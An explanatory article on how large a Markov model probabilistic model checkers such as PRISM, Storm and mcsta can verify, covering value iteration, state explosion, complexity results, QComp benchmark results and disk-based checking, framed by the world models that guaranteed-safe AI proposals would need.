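# How large a Markov model can be verified, and how large a world model guaranteed-safe AI would need

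## What a probabilistic model checker computes, and why the number of states limits it

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do something, such as fail or finish on time. An engineer models the system as a set of possible states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the question in formal logic. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the answer. The result accounts for every possible run of the model, including rare ones, whereas a simulation covers only the runs that happen to occur. Researchers wrote the first algorithms in the 1980s, chiefly to check randomised programs that were hard to prove correct by hand, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. Engineers have since applied the method to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers, satellites and robots. The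 general-purpose tools that recur in the literature are PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset.

Probabilistic model checking has long been limited by the number of states, which tends to grow beyond what a computer can handle. This limit has become relevant to AI safety through a group of proposals for guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses that name for designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable proof certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Under this definition, the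 world model should also cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the pessimistic side. A probabilistic model checker already does this on a small scale, with a Markov model as the world model and a logical formula as the specification. The size of the model it can handle depends on what it has to compute for each state.

### A robot with four states

A delivery robot in a warehouse can be modeled with four states: dock, aisle, home and crash. From the dock, the robot gets straight home with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 an obstacle forces it into a busy aisle. In the aisle it can dash or creep. Dashing gets it home with probability 0.7 and ends in a crash with probability 0.3. Creeping gets it home with probability 0.1 and ends in a crash with probability 0.1. With probability 0.8, the creeping robot stays in the aisle and chooses again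 between dashing and creeping. Home and crash are final states.

If the robot could only dash, the model would be a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Because the robot has two options, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which some steps are choices with random outcomes. A controller or an adversary may make the choices. A policy, also called a scheduler or strategy, is a rule that settles every choice. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

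The quantity of interest is the reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states. Starting from the dock, a robot that always dashes crashes with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A robot that always creeps is as likely to crash as to get home whenever it leaves the aisle, so it crashes with probability 0.5 from the aisle and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from the dock. Creeping is more dangerous because it keeps the robot exposed for longer.

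There are infinitely many more elaborate policies, such as "creep three times, then dash", but none does worse than 0.1 or better than 0.06. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, cite the general result that in every finite MDP, the maximum reachability probability is attained by some policy that depends only on the current state and makes no random choices. The same holds for the minimum.

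*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines verification as showing that a property holds under all policies. For this model, "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.1" is true, but "at most 0.08" is false because some policies exceed that limit, although always dashing would meet it. Checking all policies makes sense when nobody has inspected the controller. When the engineer can choose the policy, the same calculation with a minimum in place of the maximum finds the safest one.

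### Value iteration by hand

For four states a pencil is enough. For larger models the usual method is value iteration, which rests on one equation per state. Write x(s) for the maximum probability of ever crashing from state s. Then x(crash) = 1, x(home) = 0, and for every other state

x(s) = the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

where the sum runs over all states t and P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t. For the robot this gives

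x(dock) = 0.2 · x(aisle)

x(aisle) = max(0.3, 0.1 + 0.8 · x(aisle)).

Value iteration starts from a guess of 0 for the unknown states, puts the guess into the right-hand sides, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. The table shows four rounds. Its last two columns start from a guess of 1 instead.

| Round | Aisle, from 0 | Dock, from 0 | Aisle, from 1 | Dock, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
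| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.068 | 0.756 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0.3976 | 0.0744 | 0.7048 | 0.1512 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When the values start from 0, dashing has the higher crash probability in round 1 (0.3 against 0.1). From round 2, creeping has the higher probability, because the calculation covers enough steps to include later crashes. After k rounds, the values in the columns that start from 0 are the maximum probabilities of crashing within k steps. They rise towards the true value without exceeding it.

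The classical rule is to stop once a round changes no value by more than some small amount, but the result can still be wrong by more than that amount. With a limit of 0.01, the robot calculation stops in round 9 at 0.466 for the aisle, more than 0.03 below the true value. Underestimating a crash probability makes a system look safer than it is. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a toy MDP on which both PRISM and Storm, set to a precision of one in a million, returned 0.7248 instead of the correct 0.75.

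Interval iteration fixes this by iterating from both sides, as in the table, and stopping when the two sequences nearly meet, which gives a hard error bound. After 40 rounds the two values for the aisle differ by about 0.0001. If the robot could also wait in the aisle forever, the equation would contain the option "stay, with the present value", and the upper guess would stay at 1. Tools therefore merge each such trap into a single state beforehand. On Quatmann and Katoen's toy MDP, interval iteration gave the right answer but took roughly 300,000 rounds. Their variant, which derives the upper bound from the iteration itself, ran about 20% faster on average over a large set of benchmarks.

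The running time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the number of transitions, since each round reads every transition once. The number of rounds has little to do with the number of states. The robot model needs 62 rounds to shrink the initial error a millionfold. If creeping kept the robot in the aisle with probability 0.999 instead of 0.8, the same four states would need about 13,800. Memory is a harder limit than time, because a user can wait longer for slow convergence, but a model with too many states won't fit.

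### How the states multiply

Modellers describe a large model's variables and rules in a compact language rather than listing its states, and the tool generates the states from that description. It starts at the initial state, applies every rule, stores each new state, and continues until it finds no more. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, do this for Orchard, a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A reduced version, with two trees of two fruits each, has 90 states, while the full game, with four trees of four fruits each, has around 22,500. The same program describes both, with only three parameters changed. Most of the growth comes from the trees. Two trees with zero to two fruits left allow 3^2 = 9 combinations, and four trees with zero to four fruits left allow 5^4 = 625. The raven's position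 and the last throw of the die multiply these counts further.

State explosion is the exponential growth of the number of states with the number of variables or parallel parts. A system of n parallel parts with m states each can have up to m^n states (PRISM lecture slides, 2011), so ten parts of ten states can give 10^10 states and twenty can give 10^20. The actual number can be lower because parts that constrain one another rule out some combinations, and PRISM stores only the states the system can reach. Deadlines can also add states, because a common way to handle a deadline is to add a counter that ticks up to it. The number of states then grows with the length of the deadline as well as the number of clocks (Hartmanns and Hermanns, 2015, *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*).

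Value iteration must store the current value of every state, normally as an 8-byte number. A machine with 128 GB of memory can hold at most 1.6 × 10^10 of these values. The system of ten parts has 10^10 states, so one list of values takes 80 GB. Interval iteration keeps two lists, which take 160 GB and do not fit.

The machine must also store the transitions, which usually take more memory than the values. In the in-memory format that Hartmanns and Hermanns describe, every branch (one random outcome of one choice) has a probability, a reward and the index of the state it leads to. If a tool leaves out the rewards and uses 8 bytes each for the probability and the index, a model with three branches per state needs 56 bytes per state, including 8 for the value. At that size, 128 GB holds about 2.3 billion states.

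Adding memory only slightly increases the number of parts a model can have. Hartmanns and Hermanns put a typical workstation of 2015 at 4 to 8 GB. With 8 GB there is room for 10^9 values, enough for nine parts of ten states each. With 128 GB, sixteen times as much, there is room for ten parts. Twenty parts would need 8 × 10^20 bytes for the values alone, the memory of more than six billion 128 GB machines.

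The limits seen in practice match the arithmetic fairly well. Engineers use the mCRL2 toolset mainly for models without probabilities, where it has no values to store. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026) reports that mCRL2's explicitly generated state spaces can now reach the order of 10^10 states. The first realistic state space generated by mCRL2's predecessor had 74 states and initially took many hours. For probabilistic tools, *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) cites several recent studies in which performance dropped significantly once the model no longer fit in memory.

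A standard way to reduce the number of states is to merge those that behave identically, called bisimilar states, before any numerical work. Merging does not change the probability of any property in the usual logics. It helps only if the model has such states, and some small chains have no two distinct states that are bisimilar.

### What a reported number of states refers to

Verification papers routinely report the size of the largest model they handled. The figures range from thousands to numbers with dozens of digits, but they do not all measure the same thing.

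A state count may be the number of states that a tool enumerated. For example, the program generated each of the Orchard game's 22,500 states and stored it separately. This is called explicit-state checking, and the memory arithmetic above applies to it in full.

A reported state count may instead be the number of states that a decision diagram represents. A decision diagram is a compressed graph that stores a large, regular set of states or numbers without listing them. Methods that use one are called "symbolic". The diagram's size depends on how regular the set is and may depend very little on how many members it has. In the earlier example of twenty parts with ten states each, the state of each part can be written as four binary digits. To test whether a string of eighty digits describes a legal state, the diagram checks that each part's four digits encode one of the ten permitted values.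 Three branching nodes per part are enough for this check, so sixty nodes can represent all 10^20 states.

A decision diagram that stores numbers needs a separate end point for each distinct number, so if every state has a different crash probability, the diagram has as many end points as there are states and the compression is lost. One of PRISM's engines keeps the transitions in a diagram but the values in an ordinary list, so memory again limits the number of states, at 8 bytes each. Symbolic methods have done best on highly regular models such as communication protocols. A Bluetooth study cited in Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's 2025 survey used them to analyse chains of more than 10^10 states.

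Finally, a reported number of states may be the size of a flat model (the single model that results from multiplying out all parts of a system) that nobody built. Someone who proves a property of twenty parts with ten states each by examining each part alone has looked at 200 states, but can truthfully report a system of 10^20 states. The 10^20 measures how much the conclusion covers, not the computing effort.

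A figure of 10^10 states therefore means different things depending on how the states were handled. If a tool enumerated them, it needed about 560 GB of memory, at 56 bytes per state as in the example above. If a decision diagram held them, the calculation could have been anything from trivial to infeasible. If they belong to a flat model that was never built, the figure is only the result of a multiplication. Comparing an enumerated record with the size of an unbuilt model therefore can't show that one technique is ten orders of magnitude better than the other.

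### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory gives a fairly sharp answer to whether the state explosion comes from present methods or from the problem itself. The answer depends on how the input describes the MDP.

Suppose the input lists every state and transition. A maximum reachability probability can then be computed by solving a linear program with one unknown per state and one inequality per choice. For the robot's aisle, this means finding the smallest x with x ≥ 0.3 and x ≥ 0.1 + 0.8x, which is 0.5. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the time needed is polynomial in the length of the list. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, classifies the problem as P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. This result goes back to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis in 1987.

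Modellers, however, write compact descriptions instead of lists. Littman and colleagues call the compact form propositional and the listed form flat. In a propositional description, a state is an assignment of true or false to each fact in a set, and rules define how each action changes each fact. Their toy example, building a sand castle, has two facts (there is a moat, there is a castle) and therefore four states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and sixty-seven give more than 10^20.

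*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proved that, for models described compactly rather than as a list of states, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete. A model checker solves the same problem when it looks for the worst policy, with a crash in place of the goal. Expanding the description into an exponentially long list of states and solving a linear program takes exponential time. Conversely, every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into this one in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so neither does this one, and this conclusion does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

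Related problems are somewhat easier. If plans may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the policy is fixed, only a Markov chain remains to evaluate. Littman and colleagues show that, for policies no larger than the description of the system, this problem is PSPACE-complete when the policy may loop and PP-complete when it may not. Most computer scientists believe that these classes contain problems without polynomial-time solutions, but nobody has proved it. On paper, a known controller in a purely random environment is therefore an easier case than one that faces an adversary with free choices.

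The theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly verifies every compactly described world model and always finishes in reasonable time. It does not establish which descriptions are hard or how often engineers write them, so a particular model may still be tractable. The proof encodes arbitrary exponential-time computations as planning problems, and models of real systems such as warehouses do not usually have that structure.

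At the other extreme, a system might consist of twenty independent machines, each with ten states and a probability of 0.001 of ever failing. A single model of the whole system can have 10^20 states, but the probability that at least one machine fails is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 0.02, which can be computed on a pocket calculator. Most real systems fall between these extremes, with parts that interact but seldom all at once.

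Worst-case results can also make a problem look easier than it is. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes the polynomial bound for listed MDPs as "not particularly comforting", because the linear-programming algorithms that guarantee it are impractical for most MDPs. Tools mostly use value iteration instead. It can need a very large number of rounds in bad cases, as the robot with the 0.999 showed, but it scales better on the models people use in practice. So even when a problem has a polynomial bound, the theory is a poor guide to which algorithm will finish first.

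The hardness theorem does not apply to a verifier that is allowed to give up, returning a sound bound for some models and nothing for others, because such a verifier does not have to decide every instance. This limitation is tolerable for safety purposes, since a system without a bound can stay switched off. But nobody can promise in advance that the method will work on a particular model, so whoever designs the model has a strong reason to give it a structure that the method can use.

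## The QComp tool competitions: what general-purpose tools manage

Engineers cannot predict which models a tool will finish, so they have to find the practical limits by testing. The broadest tests are the QComp competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2023, in which developers of probabilistic model checkers and related programs ran their tools on a shared set of problems. The organisers call QComp a friendly competition and publish the results without declaring a winner.

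### The models in the benchmark set

The problems for 2019 and 2020, and for the largest test of 2023, came from a public collection of 72 models, which Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues assembled and describe in *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*. They took 24 models from an older PRISM collection, 10 from planning competitions and 7 from a library of fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. Most of the models represent communication protocols, randomised algorithms, systems studied for their reliability, planning problems, biological processes or security mechanisms.

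Almost every model has parameters, such as the number of processes, and these often determine how many states it has, as the number of trees does in the Orchard game. The collection includes 589 proposed parameter settings, which the table sorts by model type and number of states. Besides Markov chains and MDPs, the collection has three model types that include time. A continuous-time Markov chain stays in each state for a random length of time, a Markov automaton adds choices to that, and a probabilistic timed automaton is an MDP with clocks.

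| Model type | Settings | Up to 10^4 states | 10^4 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^7 | Over 10^7 | No size listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains | 91 | 40 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| MDPs | 82 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Continuous-time Markov chains | 161 | 43 | 52 | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| Markov automata | 218 | 7 | 28 | 26 | 3 | 154 |
| Probabilistic timed automata | 37 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 589 | 135 | 127 | 94 | 28 | 205 |

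Of the 384 settings with a known size, 262 give at most a million states. Only 28 give more than ten million, and half of those are plain Markov chains, without any choices. Hartmanns and colleagues set no upper limit on this largest class and do not name the instances in it, although visitors to the collection's website can filter the models by size. Another 205 settings have no known size. For some of them, this may be because nobody managed to count the states, in which case the collection has more very large models than the table suggests.

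A laptop could build and store most of these models in memory. At 56 bytes per state, as in the previous section's example, ten million states take 560 MB. A tool needs more than that while it builds the model, because it must store the variable values of every state it has visited.

### One hundred problems on a desktop computer

*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports on the first QComp. Each participant submitted a wish list of challenging instances, where an instance is a model with fixed parameters and one property to compute. The organisers picked 100 of these, favouring models that several participants had asked for and balancing the model types. Of the 100, 36 were MDPs. Participants naturally proposed problems that suited their own tools, so every tool also faced problems that its competitors had proposed.

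Nine tools took part. Four were general-purpose model checkers: PRISM, Storm, ePMC and mcsta. ePMC is an extensible checker written mostly in Java, and mcsta is the Modest Toolset's explicit-state checker, which can keep part of a model on disk. The other five were specialised programs or simulators.

Each tool had 30 minutes per instance on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-920 processor and 12 GB of memory. Hahn and colleagues chose a slow processor to spread out the running times of moderately hard problems, and a small memory to reveal which tools run out of it. They did not compare how much memory the tools used, because an ideal tool would use all the available memory if that saved time.

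An answer counted as correct if its relative error was at most 10^-3, so for a true crash probability of 0.1, an answer between 0.0999 and 0.1001 would have passed. The organisers obtained the true values from exact solvers for small models and usually from sound numerical methods for large ones, then invited the participants to refute them. The participants found one wrong value, caused by an error in translating the model, and the organisers corrected it before the runs.

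Developers could submit two commands for each instance, one with the default settings and one tuned to that instance. ePMC, mcsta and Storm all supported the same 58 instances, and PRISM supported 43 of these. The table shows how many each tool solved.

| Tool | 58 instances, default | 58 instances, tuned | 43 instances, default | 43 instances, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 45 | 53 | 37 | 43 |
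| PRISM | – | – | 39 | 41 |
| mcsta | 40 | 40 | 31 | 31 |
| ePMC | 35 | 35 | 28 | 28 |

Storm solved eight more instances with tuning, mainly because its developers chose the fastest of its four engines for each instance. These engines store the model as an explicit list, in decision diagrams, in a mixture of the two, or in decision diagrams after merging bisimilar states. PRISM's developers typically replaced its default mixed engine with explicit storage where the model fit in memory, and with pure decision diagrams for larger, regular models. Both teams had to try every engine on every instance beforehand, which Hahn and colleagues consider too much to expect of normal users. Someone who installs a tool and runs it once will probably get results closer to those in the default columns.

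Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that Storm solved more competition instances than its rivals and was generally faster. That is true of the 58 instances and of the tuned runs. But with default settings on the 43 instances that all four tools supported, PRISM solved two more than Storm.

The table doesn't show how many failures were due to size, because an instance counted as unsolved whether the tool ran out of time or memory, crashed, or gave a wrong answer. At least one model is a toy example on which ordinary value iteration fails for numerical reasons. PRISM also aborts if a numerical method has not converged after 10,000 iterations, however small the model is. The tuned version of Storm left only five of the 58 instances unsolved on a 12 GB desktop, so size can have stopped it on fewer than 10% of them. PRISM, Storm and the simulator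 modes each solved several models that no other tool solved.

The 2020 edition used the same 100 instances. According to Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, it focused on the different kinds of correctness guarantee and on the trade-off between speed and precision. This addressed the most discussed issue of 2019, which was how to compare tools that compute a hard error bound with tools that use the classical stopping rule. Tools using the classical rule often finish sooner, and their answers are usually close enough to pass. Hahn and colleagues called it unfair to compare the running times of the two. In 2019 the participants had only agreed on a common stopping threshold of 10^-6 for the methods without a bound, so the 2019 totals mix guaranteed answers, the only kind that would count in a safety argument, with answers that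 merely turned out to be right.

### Listing the states of 229 models

The 2023 edition moved on to harder kinds of problem. It had ten categories and 19 tools, though some categories only surveyed methods without running experiments. The state space exploration category bears directly on model size. It tested how quickly a tool can build the complete explicit list of a model's states, before it computes any probability.

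Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on a computer with a 16-core AMD processor and 128 GB of memory, about ten times the memory of the 2019 machine, and again allowed 30 minutes per model. They started with 229 discrete-time benchmarks from the collection. For 25 of them, about 11%, every tool either ran out of time or did not support the model, and the published figure does not separate the two causes. The table shows the results for the other 204. The entries included two engines from Momba, a Python library for quantitative models. The newer engine is experimental and can run on one core or several.

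| Engine | Built | Not supported | Out of time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, explicit | 202 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Storm, decision diagram converted to a list | 195 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Modest Toolset | 194 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Momba, older engine | 159 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Momba, newer engine on one core | 159 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Momba, newer engine in parallel | 154 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the failures were unrelated to model size. Momba's 45 unsupported models all use a feature of the common input format that Momba lacked at the time, and the Modest Toolset's nine specify their initial states in a complicated way. The only memory failures were four cases in which Storm first built a decision diagram that outgrew the memory. None of the engines that list states one by one reported an error on any of the 204 models. Compressing an irregular model into a decision diagram can therefore take more memory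 than listing its states.

Parallel exploration gave the largest speedup. On 16 cores, Momba's newer engine was on average 9.1 times as fast as on one core, and it beat every other engine on all benchmarks of significant size. But it was not yet reliable, because it ran out of time on five models that the single-core version finished.

A speed-up of 9.1 shortens the wait for a result but adds little to the size of the system that a tool can explore. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, the tool can explore 9.1 times as many states in the same half hour. That allows slightly less than one additional part in the earlier example of parallel parts with ten states each, or three additional facts if each part is a fact that is either true or false. Parallel exploration also doesn't reduce memory use, since both versions of the engine store states in the same way.

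How a tool stores each state makes a bigger difference. Momba's older engine uses at least 16 bytes for every variable, even one that can take only a few values. A state of the twenty-part system then needs 320 bytes, and 128 GB holds 400 million such states. Storm's explicit engine and Momba's newer engine pack the variables into as few bits as they need. Four bits are enough for ten values, so the same state takes 10 bytes, and 128 GB holds almost 13 billion states. Packing therefore multiplies the capacity by 32, enough for about one and a half more ten-valued parts. Both counts leave no room for the transitions or the values it computes, which a model checker must also store.

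### A game with 17 million states

Another category in 2023 used stochastic games, which extend MDPs to several players who each control some of the choices. For example, a game can model a robot whose designer picks some moves while an opponent picks others to try to make it crash. Solving such a game is harder in theory than solving an MDP of the same size, but the tools use much the same methods, including value iteration.

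Andriushchenko and colleagues compared seven configurations of several tools on 16 instances. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. The table shows five instances and four of the configurations, with times in seconds. PRISM-games extends PRISM to games, Tempest similarly extends Storm, and PET can check a model by exploring only part of it.

| Game | States | PRISM-games, symbolic | PRISM-games, explicit | Tempest | PET |
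|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 2,025,000 | 4.0 | 50.1 | 101.3 | 39.6 |
| Safe navigation, smaller | 2,592,845 | 16.2 | 544.2 | 518.5 | 519.4 |
| Investors | 14,569,251 | 62.8 | out of memory | 171.2 | out of time |
| Safe navigation, larger | 17,052,941 | 110.8 | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | out of time | out of time | 98.6 | out of time |

Only the symbolic engine of PRISM-games finished the game with 17 million states, taking under two minutes. The other six configurations hit the ten-minute time limit, not the 8 GB memory limit, so some might have finished if given an hour. On the investors game, the explicit engine of PRISM-games ran out of memory, but Tempest, which also stores states explicitly, solved the game within the same 8 GB.

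The number of states is a poor predictor of the symbolic engine's running time. In the hallway game, the number of states grew 81-fold from the smallest version to the largest, from 25,000 to 2,025,000, but the running time rose only from 1.8 to 4.0 seconds. In safe navigation, the number of states grew 6.6-fold and the running time 6.8-fold, so the diagram no longer kept the time from growing with the number of states. On ManyMec, the symbolic engine failed with only 75,002 states, though it finished a version with 30,002.

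The symbolic engine and Tempest both used value iteration without a hard error bound. Four configurations, including PET, guarantee an error of at most 10^-6. The largest game any of them solved was a smaller investors instance with 4,058,751 states, which took PET 153 seconds. Under these conditions, the largest game solved with a guarantee was about a quarter of the size of the largest game solved at all.

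### Which failures remain when the model fits in memory

*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study outside the competition, compares methods for computing probabilities and expected rewards once the model is in memory. It leaves out symbolic methods and does not count the time spent exploring states. It includes only the 366 benchmark instances that both Storm and mcsta can build within five minutes, so it does not test the largest models, but it does show what goes wrong with models that fit in memory.

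For their detailed tests, Hartmanns and colleagues put together 80 instances from several collections. They kept only instances on which at least one algorithm needed more than 5 seconds and at least one succeeded in under 120 seconds, so the set leaves out any instance that no algorithm solved quickly. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes, including the time to build the model.

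Storm's ordinary value iteration failed to return a result on only one of the 80 instances. Interval iteration, which gives a hard error bound, failed on three, a smaller difference than the 2019 discussion might suggest. A variant of value iteration that gets exact answers by working with fractions solved only 25 instances in the time allowed.

Linear programming did far worse than value iteration, although it is the method with the polynomial bound. The best linear programming solver in that comparison, the commercial program Gurobi, returned no result on 32 of the 80 instances when run from Storm without special optimisations. The exact solver Z3 returned no result on 79.

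A further experiment, with a ten-minute limit, counted time-outs separately from other errors. It used an optimisation that splits each model into blocks and solves them one after another. At their default precisions, Gurobi ran out of time on 16 instances and stopped with an error on 3, while HiGHS, an open-source solver, ran out of time on 21 and stopped with an error on 1. Running out of memory is one possible error, so it accounts for at most three of Gurobi's failures and one of HiGHS's. When linear programming fails on a model that fits in memory, the cause is usually lack of time.

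The solvers have improved slightly. On 16 processor threads, Gurobi's November 2021 version solved 51 instances and its November 2023 version solved 56. Merging bisimilar states before the calculation took more time than it saved on almost all the instances. It can still be worthwhile if the reduced model will be reused or if the tool can merge states without first listing them.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

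None of these tests was designed to find the largest model a tool can handle. The 2019 instances came from the participants' own wish lists, and developers have little reason to request a model that no tool can finish, because it would not distinguish one tool from another. The sizes therefore reflect what developers thought feasible within half an hour on the machines they expected. The 2026 guide's selection rule has a similar effect, since it excludes models that are too hard for every method.

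The share of solved instances depends on this choice, because almost every model has parameters that the organisers could have raised to make the share as low as they liked. Storm solved 53 of the 58 instances, so it met nearly all of its competitors' expectations, but this does not show that probabilistic model checkers can handle nine out of ten systems. The instances were also known in advance, which the organisers accepted because they trusted the participants not to adapt their tools to them.

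The machine used in 2019 was modest, but a newer processor would probably not have changed the broad comparison between methods. Hartmanns and colleagues repeated part of their experiments on nine machines, between one and nine years old, and found the same general trends on all of them, although the relative speed of two algorithms on a single instance could shift by 30% or more. More memory would have let tools attempt larger models, but the benchmark set contains few models large enough to show the difference.

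The results give a lower bound on what the tools can do. Tempest handled 14.6 million states with explicit storage in 8 GB, so it used at most about 550 bytes per state. If memory and time grow in proportion to the number of states, a machine with 128 GB could handle 16 times as many, about 230 million, in roughly 46 minutes on one core. That is a tenth of the 2.3 billion states calculated in the previous section for the same amount of memory. The difference may come from the tool's overhead, or only from nobody in the competition having given it a larger game.

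## A 3.5-billion-state model checked from disk

In 2015, Hartmanns and Hermanns checked an MDP with 3.57 billion states on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They kept the model on a hard disk and loaded one small piece of it at a time. At 56 bytes per state, even 128 GB of memory would hold only 2.3 billion states.

A typical workstation then had 1 TB or more of disk space, over a hundred times its memory. But a magnetic disk is extremely slow unless it reads or writes a file from start to end. Ordinary exploration and value iteration both look up states in practically random order, so a method that works from disk has to arrange the calculation to go through every file in sequence.

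### Splitting the model into partitions

The user supplies an expression over the model's variables that assigns each state to a partition, a group of states small enough to fit in memory. Suppose the warehouse robot has to make 100 deliveries and the model counts them. The number of the current delivery can serve as the partition. A robot on its seventh delivery either stays in partition 7 or, once it gets home, enters partition 8.

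The tool, mcsta, starts with the partition that contains the initial state and generates new states from there, as in ordinary exploration. When a transition leads into another partition, mcsta adds the new state to that partition's waiting list on disk. Once it has explored every state it can in the current partition, mcsta unloads that partition and loads the next. It cycles through the partitions until none gains a new state.

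During exploration, mcsta also writes each partition's transitions to a file. Each entry needs the number of the state it leads to, but that number isn't available if the state belongs to a partition that isn't loaded. In that case mcsta writes the state's place in the waiting list, with a minus sign to mark it as provisional, and corrects the entry on the next round. The file lists the outcomes of a choice before the choice, and the choices of a state before the state, so it needs no extra numbers to show which entries belong together. Standard compression shrank the files by a factor of 7 to 10 and hardly changed the running time, because the time saved on disk access made up for the extra computation.

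Value iteration then goes through the partitions in reverse order, starting with the robot's hundredth delivery. The crash probabilities there depend on no other partition, so mcsta can iterate until they settle and never return to them. Partition 99 needs only its own transitions and the settled values of partition 100, and so on down to partition 1. If the robot could return from delivery 8 to delivery 7, the values in those two partitions would depend on each other, and mcsta would have to repeat the whole pass until the values settled.

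### Results on the laptop

Hartmanns and Hermanns tried the method on five models from the literature. They used a 2 TB magnetic USB drive and limited each run to 12 hours. The table shows some of the larger instances, with sizes in millions of states.

| Model | States | Partitions | Largest partition | Exploration (minutes) | Value iteration (minutes) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
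| Retransmission protocol | 3,573.3 | 2,177 | 4.8 | 418.5 | 38.1 | 1.8 |
| Wireless network | 2,186.7 | 605 | 15.1 | 502.6 | 30.7 | 3.5 |
| File server | 335.9 | 802 | 0.4 | 43.9 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Ethernet, smaller | 133.3 | 16 | 33.0 | 19.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Ethernet, larger | 2,596.0 | – | – | out of memory | – | – |
| Consensus, smaller | 168.5 | 12 | 16.8 | 33.9 | 660.3 | 6.9 |
| Consensus, larger | 195.4 | – | – | out of time | – | – |

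The retransmission protocol sends a file in 128 frames and resends a lost frame up to 12 times. Hartmanns and Hermanns computed two probabilities of reaching certain states before a deadline. They partitioned the states by frame number and elapsed time. Both only increase, so a run that leaves a partition cannot return to it, and each partition leads directly to at most two others. The calculation took 7.6 hours and 30 GB of disk space, or about 8 bytes per state, presumably after compression. Exploring the states took 92% of the time.

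Using the disk added surprisingly little time. The largest model that mcsta could handle entirely in memory on this laptop was a version of the same protocol with 37.4 million states, which took 3.6 minutes and used 7.3 GB of memory. From disk, the same model took 4.6 minutes and used 0.2 GB. Using the disk raised the limit for this protocol almost a hundredfold, to 3.5 billion states.

The 3.57-billion-state result has no guaranteed error bound, because mcsta used the classical stopping rule. The error is probably small in this case, since the clock only moves forward and a run cannot loop for long before the deadline passes.

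The partitions don't have to be perfectly ordered. In the wireless network model they contained some loops, and exploration needed five rounds, but mcsta still finished in under nine hours. Earlier studies of the network's protocol had shortened its transmission times to keep the model small. Hartmanns and Hermanns used the values from the standard, with a time step of one microsecond.

The Ethernet model failed because its states were spread unevenly over the partitions. Nodes that share a cable count their collisions, and the sum of these counts determined each state's partition. The sum never decreases, which gives the partitions a good order, but many more states have a middling sum than a very low or very high one. In the version with 133 million states, the largest of the 16 partitions held a quarter of them. If the same share applied to the larger version, a single partition would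 have about 640 million states, far too many for 8 GB. Hartmanns and Hermanns wrote their partitioning rules by hand. Techniques for constructing good rules automatically already existed, though not in mcsta, so a better rule might have made it possible to check this model.

The consensus protocol failed because probabilities had to pass back and forth across all the partitions in very small steps, and each pass meant reading the files again. In this protocol, eight processes make random moves on a shared counter until they agree on a decision, and the partitions followed the counter, which goes up as well as down. A better spread of states across the partitions wouldn't fix this. Value iteration took 11 hours on the version with 168 million states, even though Hartmanns and Hermanns had loosened the stopping threshold from 10^-6 to 0.02. The version with 195 million states exceeded the 12-hour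 limit, while PRISM, using only decision diagrams, solved it in 50 minutes. The largest partition stayed at 16.8 million states in every version that finished, so memory was not the obstacle.

### How much of the size comes from the deadline

With the same settings but no deadline, the retransmission protocol has 141.5 million states. Adding a clock that runs to 512 time units multiplies this number by 25. Most of the record model's 3.5 billion states are therefore copies of the same protocol states at different times.

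The disk method handles this kind of growth particularly well because a longer deadline adds partitions without making them larger. Memory use stays almost the same, and running time grows in proportion to the deadline. For the file server, raising the deadline from 100 to 800 increased the model from 34 million to 336 million states, but memory use rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 GB.

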